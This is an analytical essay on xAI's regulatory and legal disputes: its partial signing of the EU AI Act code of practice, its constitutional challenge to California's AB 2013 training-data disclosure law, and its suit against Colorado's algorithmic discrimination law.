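### The case for signing only the safety chapter

xAI announced its decision on X on 31 July 2025, two days before Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quoted the company as saying that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions a clear over-reach. The statement named no particular requirement, so the argument behind it has to come from the rules themselves.

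The basic distinction between safety and the rest is reasonable. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims may never have used it, and no payment can undo the harm, which is a good reason for rules that apply before release. A copyright dispute usually involves an identifiable owner and a company with money, and a court can award compensation later. Someone who wants governments to intervene in advance only where the damage would be irreversible could consistently support Article 55 and oppose much of Article 53. Musk's comparison of AI with other products that endanger the public fits this position well.

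One could also object that the documentation duties cover too many models. They begin at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047, so they apply to models that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe. Engineers have to spend time on documents that do little to prevent one and which may also contain commercially valuable information. xAI has also made a trade-secret argument in its suit against California's training-data law, as Sokhansanj (2026) describes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

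On copyright, xAI's best argument is probably about territory. Copyright law is national, so a company that copies a book onto a server in Tennessee is ordinarily subject to American law for the copying. But the EU's copyright policy requirement applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines this problem, with particular attention to opt-outs. xAI could argue that the EU is using access to its market to impose European copyright choices on training done lawfully elsewhere.

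The chapter was also open-ended when companies had to decide whether to sign. Signatories promised to respect suitable opt-out protocols beyond robots.txt, but in December 2025 the Commission was still asking the public which protocols those should be, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). A cautious lawyer might well advise against signing a promise whose contents would be decided later. The chapter also includes details that the Act doesn't spell out, such as the complaints procedure and the safeguards on outputs. Meta, which refused the whole code, likewise said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

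### Replies to xAI

The opt-out comes from a 2019 EU directive, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. The copyright chapter mostly explains how a crawler can find and obey such a reservation. The recitals also tie the proportionate measures to a company's size, and the extra protocols must be technically workable and either official standards or widely adopted. These limits answer some of the worry about open-ended promises, though xAI couldn't have known from them in July 2025 exactly what it would have to build.

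The territorial argument also has a fairly good answer. Governments often set conditions for products sold in their markets, regardless of the law where those products are made. Europe can require imported cars to meet its safety rules, for example. If copyright conditions applied only to training inside the EU, a developer could train abroad, ignore the opt-outs and then compete in Europe with companies that had respected them. But the car comparison can't settle whether respect for copyright should be a condition for selling a model, which is what the disagreement is about.

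Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that 38 organisations of creators and rightsholders were dissatisfied with the EU's implementation package because it doesn't give them enough information to exercise their rights. An author who doesn't know which works a company used can hardly tell whether it ignored an opt-out. The Commission describes its template for the training summary as a minimum that still protects trade secrets. The template falls short of what these groups want, but it may still require more than xAI would choose to disclose.

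On innovation, the Commission says signing places less administrative burden on a company than proving compliance in other ways. xAI gave no estimate of what complying with the two chapters it refused would cost. Small European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias signed all three chapters, which suggests the cost is manageable, although those companies may have different business models and less to lose from disclosure.

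The experts who drafted the safety chapter, which xAI signed, had a similar concern about that chapter's scope. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement released with the text, they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass 10^25 operations and urged the Commission to keep the duties limited to the frontier. If xAI was objecting to rules that cover too many models, it had some reason to raise the same objection to Article 55.

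xAI's later filings also make the copyright chapter look less alien to its practice than "over-reach" implies. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, the company wrote that it respects opt-out signals, but its only example was X users who had opted out of training. The update for Grok 4.6, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), appeared on 12 August under the company's new name and went further. There the company wrote that it also respects instructions not to train on web content, and that it uses an American government list of piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. It described such sites in almost the same words as the code.

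xAI's stated practices only partly match the code. The code requires companies to exclude sites that European authorities recognise as infringers, while xAI uses the American list only as a "signal". xAI also doesn't mention robots.txt, and its claims are unaudited. But if they are accurate, xAI already does a good part of what the crawling measures require, and its remaining objection would be mostly to the other measures, or to a formal promise that the Commission and rightsholders could hold it to.

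### What refusing two chapters changes

The Commission lists xAI separately from the full signatories and states that it must show compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". xAI has to tell the AI Office what measures it uses and explain why they satisfy Article 53. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the code. xAI is therefore still measured to some extent against the chapters it refused, which it thinks go too far.

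The Commission also warns that companies outside the code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. xAI, which objects to bureaucracy, could therefore end up with more paperwork than if it had signed. In return, it can design its own measures and doesn't have to run the code's complaints system for rightsholders.

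The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's labelling rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models. Based on 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $96 million for xAI alone, or about $560 million if the Commission could count all of SpaceX's revenue.

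xAI's position lies between that of Meta and that of its other large rivals. A copy of the Commission's list from September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta signed nothing, so it has to demonstrate its compliance with Article 55 by its own route too. xAI was the only company on the list to have signed a single chapter.

Signing the whole code hasn't guaranteed openness about training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies for releasing models without a meaningful summary of their training data, even though they had signed the code. By March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI, Google and xAI had failed to publish one. xAI published its first in July, a few weeks before enforcement began.

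The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin (AIAL) grades the summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people such as rightsholders. The grades in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* show little difference between xAI and its main competitors:

| Company and model | Chapters signed | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Pleias 1.0 | All three | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | All three | C+ | C |
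| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | All three | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | All three | C | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Safety and security | C | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | C | D+ |

These grades measure only the summary, which isn't part of the code, so they can't show whether the copyright chapter improves a company's conduct. But they make it hard to argue that xAI's refusal to sign the chapter left the public knowing less about xAI's training data than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

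Grok 4.5's summary is vague in much the same way as the others. xAI reported using more than 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those are the highest bands on the form. Maynard notes that an open model with only three billion parameters falls in the same text band, so readers can learn little about scale from the answer. xAI named types of website that it crawled, such as patent databases and community sites, but didn't list domains. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review dated 7 August, found that no provider had listed the specific sites it crawled.

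AIAL also rightly criticised xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material, an omission that matters given the images Grok has produced. But AIAL went too far in adding that xAI listed no relevant measures, because the company described filters and classifiers for illegal content in general.

On the summary form, xAI ticked "No" to the question of whether it had signed the code "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights". Maynard took this to mean that the company hadn't signed the code at all, but the Commission's list shows that it signed the safety chapter. "No" is correct only for the copyright commitments that the question concerns.

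### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Grok 3, have until August 2027 to comply, but Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 and had no such extension.

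The office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set, which included questions about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

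The Commission hasn't named the recipients. xAI doesn't seem to fit the description of the 30 companies, since it had published summaries in July and August. But it could well have received the safety questions. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models got these additional questions under Article 55, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models were among those contacted. Even if xAI received a request, that wouldn't mean the Commission suspected it of a breach. A request for information is not a finding against anyone, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

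The companies the Commission has publicly pressed are OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) relays a report that the Commission asked both for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. He also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. That concern applies equally to xAI's safety commitments.

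As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a formal AI Act proceeding, fine or finding of breach against xAI. The European actions known to involve Grok rest on other laws. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared there. In November, Ireland's data protection regulator got X to stop training models on data from its Grok Bot agent, as UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* reported. The AI Act now covers part of the dispute over images, because since 2 December it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent.

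## The lawsuit against California's training-data law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, a disclosure law that asks for much the same information as the EU's training summary. The law is much milder than SB 1047, which Musk had supported, yet xAI has spent most of a year trying to block it.

### What AB 2013 requires

Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The law has no compute threshold. According to *California's AB 2013* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, it covers anyone, including companies and government agencies, who builds or substantially alters a generative AI system that the Californian public can use. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore count as a developer.

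Public.law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires a developer to post documentation on its own website before it releases a system, and again before each substantial modification, whether or not it charges for use. The requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022, which includes every version of Grok.

The main requirement is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover. The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, say whether it bought or licensed them, and explain how they further the system's purpose. It must state the types of data points and their number, which can be a range or an estimate. It must say whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate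 consumer information, or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. It must also describe any cleaning or processing, give the collection period and the dates of first use, and say whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

AB 2013 does not expressly require a developer to release the data, list individual works, or publish its code or model weights. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her which source to check and when the company collected it, but she would have no searchable list of works. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, and systems developed for federal national security purposes.

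The statute has no enforcement mechanism of its own and, as Conventus Law points out, no provision on trade secrets. The state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general sue a business whose practices break some other law. A court can order the business to comply and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Nobody yet knows how a court would count violations when a web page is missing or not detailed enough. The penalties would be trivial for xAI if the court counted one violation per model, but not if it counted one per Californian user.

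### The claim that California is taking property

In its complaint, xAI asked the court to declare AB 2013 unconstitutional and permanently bar the attorney general from enforcing it (Goodwin, 2026). The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It then developed its arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January.

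xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. On value, xAI used the example of legal data. Many developers might collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, while one that also used Justia, a legal website, might train a better model. Rivals that learned of the extra source could simply go and get it. Even if every source is public, a company may have found a combination that works unusually well, and courts have accepted that such combinations can be trade secrets. On secrecy, xAI described confidentiality agreements, time-limited access for staff who need the data, security alerts and simulated breaches.

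The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Because publishing a trade secret ends its secrecy, xAI argued that disclosure destroys the whole property and that California can't demand it without paying. It relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court held that a California rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking because it took away the owners' right to keep people out.

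xAI argued that it should also win if the court applied the looser balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic harm, and the character of the government's action. xAI had started investing in its datasets in early 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced, and the law also applies to older models. It gives companies no way to mark anything confidential. In xAI's view, the law would mainly benefit competitors, who have the skill and motive to use the information, while knowing the size of a dataset is of little use to ordinary users.

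This is a serious argument, but *Monsanto* also creates a problem for xAI. The Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after Congress had made clear that the government might disclose it, since the company then knew the terms. By xAI's own account, it started training Grok 4.1 in May 2025, eight months after Newsom signed AB 2013, so it can hardly have expected secrecy for data it chose only for that model. The expectations argument is much stronger for Grok 1, which xAI started training in August 2023. xAI could answer that Monsanto was seeking a government licence to sell pesticides, whereas permission to sell a chatbot isn't a special benefit that the state grants. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in a 2015 case about raisins, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*.

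Critics also doubt that a summary would reveal any secret. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Hattingh accepts that xAI probably has valuable knowledge about how to select training data, but argues that if the company had invented a new filter, it could say that it filters its data without explaining how. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objects that xAI is claiming ownership of personal, commercial and copyrighted material it got from other people. That objection is weaker, because xAI is claiming its knowledge of what it collected and how it combined the material, and that knowledge can be secret even when the material belongs to somebody else.

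### The claim that the law is vague

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give fair notice of what it requires. xAI pointed out that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". A company that copies a million websites might have one dataset called "the public internet" or a million separate ones, and under the first reading it could comply by writing one sentence. The statute also doesn't explain how detailed a high-level summary must be, and xAI said it couldn't tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages.

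The law is also open-ended. A summary must cover the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so a company that addresses all twelve can't be sure it has complied. One provision refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could include datasets that engineers examined and rejected. xAI argued that a cautious company would disclose more than it had to or drop datasets that it feared the state might consider biased.

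xAI's uncertainty about the level of detail seems reasonable. It is less obvious that a court should strike down the whole statute for that reason, when guidance from the attorney general or a narrow ruling on what "high-level" means could fix most of the problem.

### The claim of compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, even when the speech would be plain facts. xAI cited *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court rejected a rule that required professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of the money reached the charity, though donors might well have wanted to know. xAI also cited *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court ruled against a California law requiring pregnancy centres to post a notice about state-funded abortion services.

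xAI's most useful precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case X brought before xAI bought the company. The Ninth Circuit applied the strictest constitutional test to a California law that made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies. xAI argued that a law making it publish statements about its data is no different. California can reply that the earlier law came close to asking for an opinion, because it made companies state how they handled contested categories such as hate speech, while the number of tokens in a dataset is a fact about a product.

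xAI went further and accused the state of discriminating by viewpoint, which courts treat as especially suspect. It had two grounds. AB 2013 exempts security, aviation and defence systems, which xAI took to mean that the state considers some subjects important enough to keep secret and others not. A legislative analysis also said that disclosure would help to identify and mitigate bias in AI systems. Since a model learns from its data, xAI argued, a state that exposes companies to criticism for "biased" data is indirectly trying to change what their models say.

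The exemptions are poor evidence of viewpoint discrimination, because an aircraft system doesn't express a political view that California might prefer to Grok's. The argument about bias is stronger, because a government can put real pressure on a speaker through publicity, and xAI markets Grok as less politically biased than its rivals. But the law requires the same disclosures from a developer whatever its model says, and it doesn't let the state order changes to the data.

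xAI's last point doesn't depend on viewpoint at all. Consumers care how well a model performs, so the state could have asked for test results, which xAI says it already publishes in "model cards", instead of details about training. AB 2013 also covers old models that few people still use. On this view, the law is a bad way to inform consumers even if informing them is a good aim.

### Three levels of review

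How much California must prove depends on which test the court applies to the speech claim.

| Level of review | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The district court |
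| Rational basis, in the form the Supreme Court used in *Zauderer* (1985) | It requires factual, uncontroversial information, is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and isn't unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

Most of the disagreement is about commercial speech, meaning speech about the sale of goods and services. Courts protect it less than other speech, partly because they protect it for the buyer's benefit. *Zauderer* concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs because he had little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about his own service.

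Whether the duty to disclose a dataset's size survives could depend on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling reason for each reader to have that number, and xAI could defeat the rule by suggesting a less intrusive way to inform people. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would need to show that the number actually helps consumers choose. Under *Zauderer*, a reasonable connection between the number and an informed choice would probably be enough, if publishing it wasn't a great burden.

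xAI would probably win if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, while California would probably win under *Zauderer*. The outcome under intermediate scrutiny is the hardest to predict because it depends on evidence that neither side has yet had to produce at trial. Transformer reports that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing and could delay legislation. The court's choice of test therefore also affects safety disclosure laws such as California's SB 53.

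### Judge Bernal's refusal of an injunction

To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, and that fairness and the public interest favoured blocking the law. Judge Jesus Bernal heard arguments on 23 February 2026 and, according to PPC Land, then asked the state for a further filing. In an order dated 4 March and reported the next day, he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

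On trade secrets, he found that xAI was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), though he acknowledged that datasets play an important role in AI training. "As pled" seems to leave room for a better complaint, perhaps one that describes particular secrets and shows how an honest summary would expose them. To keep those secrets from becoming public, xAI could ask to file the details under seal, which courts regularly allow.

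On the speech claim, Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, even though a data summary isn't an advertisement, because it gives people information for choosing among AI products. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical or scientific data before relying on it. He saw nothing political in that. He also noted that the remark about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, which had argued for the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically slanted, but consumers are entitled to do that.

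He then chose intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. The order attributes the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, although xAI had asked for strict scrutiny in its motion and never cited the case there.

California has a reasonable argument that Bernal was too cautious about *Zauderer* and chose a stricter test than precedent required. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a notice about radio-frequency radiation that shops had to give mobile phone buyers, and held that the test can apply even when the government's interest is not preventing deception.

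Even under the test the judge chose, his ruling was far from a full victory for the state. xAI lost because it had to show that it was likely to win, but he wrote that it had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing". He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he also wrote that a trial might show that high-level summaries are of little use, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He added that mere consumer curiosity is generally not a substantial state interest.

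The vagueness claim fared worst. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" is not perfectly clear on its own, but said it comes with a precise list. xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and hadn't alleged that the term was ambiguous by the industry's standards. He also thought a non-exhaustive list was unlikely to make the law too vague, since the Ninth Circuit had upheld standards with no list at all. He left the difference between "training" and "development" data for later, when the parties could produce evidence of what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words.

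The order left AB 2013 in force but, as Mondaq rightly stresses, did not declare it constitutional. It also left most of the factual questions open, including the central question of whether anyone benefits from the required training-data summaries.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to Moreno, its brief of May 2026 described Bernal's decision as "flawed from top to bottom". Transformer reports that the company kept all three claims and again asked for strict scrutiny on speech.

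California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied in July that AB 2013 requires facts that help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state also defended public transparency as an important governmental interest (Weld, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, 2026). Adding that argument was wise if Bernal was right that curiosity isn't enough. The state has a stronger case if it can name decisions that the information would improve, such as a hospital's choice of a model for its staff.

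Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, treats the disclosures as commercial speech and favours the lenient test. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also argued for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products to circulate. It thought AB 2013 would survive that review because the law informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The institute is concerned about a few large companies controlling what the public can learn about the systems that shape its information, although a defender of the First Amendment might have been expected to worry about compelled speech instead.

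CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers responded to xAI's argument that consumers should look at performance. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination". This happens when a model's training data include the questions or answers of a test it later takes, so its score may reflect memory more than ability. Consumers therefore can't fully trust a test result without knowing something about the model's training.

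This is a good reply to xAI in principle, but no one could tell from a summary that says only "publicly available internet data" whether a particular test was in the training data. The researchers' argument supports detailed disclosure, which is also the kind most likely to expose a trade secret. If California says that brief summaries are enough, it weakens xAI's trade-secret claim but makes it harder to show that the law helps consumers. Insisting on detail would make the benefit to consumers easier to show but strengthen xAI's claim.

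The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Atkins, the panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case, and the judges cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The drug-price decision is almost certainly *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), about an Oregon law. xAI had already tried to distinguish it by pointing out that some disclosure laws require officials to decide case by case whether the public needs a piece of information, while AB 2013 orders every developer to publish without that step. The distinction is real and helps the trade-secret claim, but it helps the speech claim less, because that claim would apply to both laws.

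Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. A ruling for California would not necessarily end the case, because the appeal concerns only the temporary order. If the court affirmed that order, the case would return to Bernal, and xAI could try to prove that the summaries don't help consumers. Congress could also make the lawsuit moot by passing a federal law that displaces AB 2013.

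### What xAI and its rivals have posted

xAI says compliance would destroy its trade secrets, but it has published a disclosure under AB 2013. xAI (2025) put it at the very end of its safety framework, in a document dated 30 December, the day after it sued. In a footnote to its motion, xAI called this a precaution and said that the disclosure "does not reveal its trade secrets". The disclosure follows the law's twelve topics in order. Its answers for the models up to Grok 4.1 can be set beside what the company told the EU in August 2026 about Grok 4.5 and 4.6:

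| Topic | California disclosure, December 2025 | EU summary, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors and internal data | Also names X and Cursor, a coding tool |
| Purpose | Truth-seeking, understanding the universe and speeding up discovery | Crawled data improve language understanding and reasoning |
| Number of data points | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens, plus bands for images, audio and video |
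| Types | Repeats the sources and lists training techniques | Scientific text, legal documents, code, images, audio and video |
| Copyright, trademark, patent | Public-domain data and data xAI has "the necessary rights" to use | Reports licences from rightsholders |
| Bought or licensed | Some of it | Licensed text and images, plus other private datasets |
| Personal information | May be included incidentally | Filters reduce it; user data may be used, subject to opt-outs |
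| Aggregate consumer information | May be included incidentally | No separate answer |
| Cleaning | Yes, for each stage of training | Filtering for quality, duplicates and illegal content |
| Collection period | Since March 2023, continuing | Crawling from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| First use | Month when training started, for each model | Not given |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, including data from Grok 4.3 |

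Some of xAI's answers under the California law barely respond to the questions. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include any data under copyright, trademark or patent. xAI answered that it has the rights it needs, which is a legal conclusion and doesn't disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material. Its reference to "third parties" doesn't identify a source or an owner either. xAI was fairly precise about dates, saying that it started training Grok 3, Grok 4 and two smaller models around September 2024, which might be of some interest to rivals.

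OpenAI's answers are similar. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It describes the data's purpose as helping OpenAI's systems understand language and the world, and thereby support creativity, science and medicine. It gives the size as trillions of tokens, which is if anything slightly less informative than xAI's "trillions to tens of trillions."

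Anthropic has posted a summary too. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's and notes that neither company names specific datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the summary's style that a chatbot wrote it, and that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously. In a separate notice about model training, Anthropic says that its crawler respects robots.txt and doesn't enter password-protected pages, and that its third-party data, which it describes only by category, may include physical texts and non-public datasets from businesses.

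xAI sued even though its published answers were as general as those of two rivals with much to lose, which had not sued, as Sokhansanj observed in January 2026. xAI says it has given away no secrets, which counts against any claim that AB 2013 has already deprived it of them. If California accepts the December text, xAI has little to complain about under the takings clause.

The suit may still be genuine. xAI told the court that the state might find its disclosure insufficient and demand more. That is a real possibility, because a regulator could naturally read the statute's phrase "the sources or owners of the datasets" as a request for names. Johnston's criticism of the summaries indirectly helps xAI here, because if all these vague documents fall short of the law, complying with it would reveal much more. When Sokhansanj wrote, the state had not enforced the law against anyone, so there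 was no official answer on how much detail it requires.

A provision for redacting trade secrets would remove much of the conflict. Sokhansanj, also writing for LawAI, contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, which lets developers redact such information from their public safety disclosures. AB 2013 could have required the twelve answers while letting a company redact a supplier's name and explain why. Some companies would no doubt redact too much, but the provision would give California a far better reply to the takings claim.

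### Training on X posts

The clearest difference between xAI's California and EU disclosures concerns the social network X. In the California text, xAI mentions "data from users" but doesn't name X. In its first EU summary, in July 2026, xAI listed "social media posts" among the types of content and mentioned X only when describing its opt-out. Five weeks later, xAI specified posts and images from X, and audio and clips from X videos. It also says it may train on people's conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs.

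xAI may use X users' data by default, excluding only those who opt out. An account-level opt-out also does little for someone who appears in another person's photograph or whose writing another user has copied into a post.

The August summary only partly undermines xAI's trade-secret claims. Naming X as a source reveals very little, because xAI's group owns the network and can restrict rivals' access to it. The same is largely true of the "anonymized Cursor workflow data" that xAI used for Grok 4.6, since SpaceX has bought Cursor. Naming the supplier of a licensed dataset that OpenAI could also buy would reveal more, and xAI left its suppliers unnamed in both EU summaries. Its conduct is therefore consistent with a narrow trade-secret claim about particular sources that others could copy. It is much harder to reconcile with the lawsuit's broader claim that the size of xAI's datasets is also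 a secret, because the company has now published a size range in both California and Europe.

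## Lawsuits over what AI systems may decide or produce

California's AB 2013 requires xAI to describe its training data but does not regulate Grok's answers. xAI has also sued over two state laws that affect what Grok does: Colorado's law on discrimination in important decisions and Minnesota's ban on fake nude images. X, its social network, has challenged two laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos of real people.

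### What Colorado required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, meaning any that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or a home. The classification depended on how a system was used, so Grok would be high-risk if a Denver hospital used it to rank job applicants, but not if the hospital used it only to write a newsletter.

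The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Differential impact can occur without bad intent. For example, a screening tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment may reject more women than men, even if it has no data on the applicants' sex. But the impact had to be unlawful, so an unequal result was not automatically a violation.

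Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". They had to give business customers documentation on the system's limits, training data and how they had tested it for bias. They also had to publish a statement on how they managed these risks, and warn the attorney general and known customers within 90 days of finding that a system had probably caused discrimination. Unlike AB 2013, the law expressly let developers withhold trade secrets from these disclosures.

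Deployers, the businesses that use the systems, had most of the duties that a rejected applicant would notice. The hospital would have had to assess its screening tool every year and tell applicants beforehand that it was using it. If it rejected an applicant, it would have had to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also describes a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk-management framework and took steps to find and correct violations.

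### xAI's argument that Colorado would rewrite Grok

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) starts from the idea that building a model is a long series of editorial choices. Engineers choose the training data, write or select model answers, decide which responses to reward, and give the finished system standing instructions. A developer from Oklahoma City who disliked the Denver Nuggets, xAI suggested, could train a model to name the rival team's star as the best basketball player. The Supreme Court has extended free-speech protection to video games and to the way social networks select posts, and xAI argued that designing a model deserves the same protection.

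xAI's own choice, as it described it, is to make Grok "maximally truth-seeking", whether or not the answer is politically acceptable. It argued that reducing disparate impact would mean changing that design. One method in the research literature adds "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer", so that the model associates the job less with men. Other methods change what the model learns to prefer or filter its answers. In xAI's view, Colorado would be making it replace Grok's candid answers with ones the state finds fairer. Users would lose too, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

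The claim about diversity rests on an exemption in Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excluded the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the state was therefore penalising one kind of unequal treatment and approving another, according to its own view of racial justice, and then requiring xAI to build that view into Grok. The company cited *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI reasoned that the state likewise can't make an AI developer express a message it rejects.

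This argument is strongest for a general-purpose model. A company that sells only a hiring tool can adjust it without affecting anything else, but xAI builds its consumer chatbot and its business products on the same model, Grok. If it retrained Grok to satisfy Colorado's rule on hiring, the change might also affect what the chatbot tells a student in Texas about discrimination.

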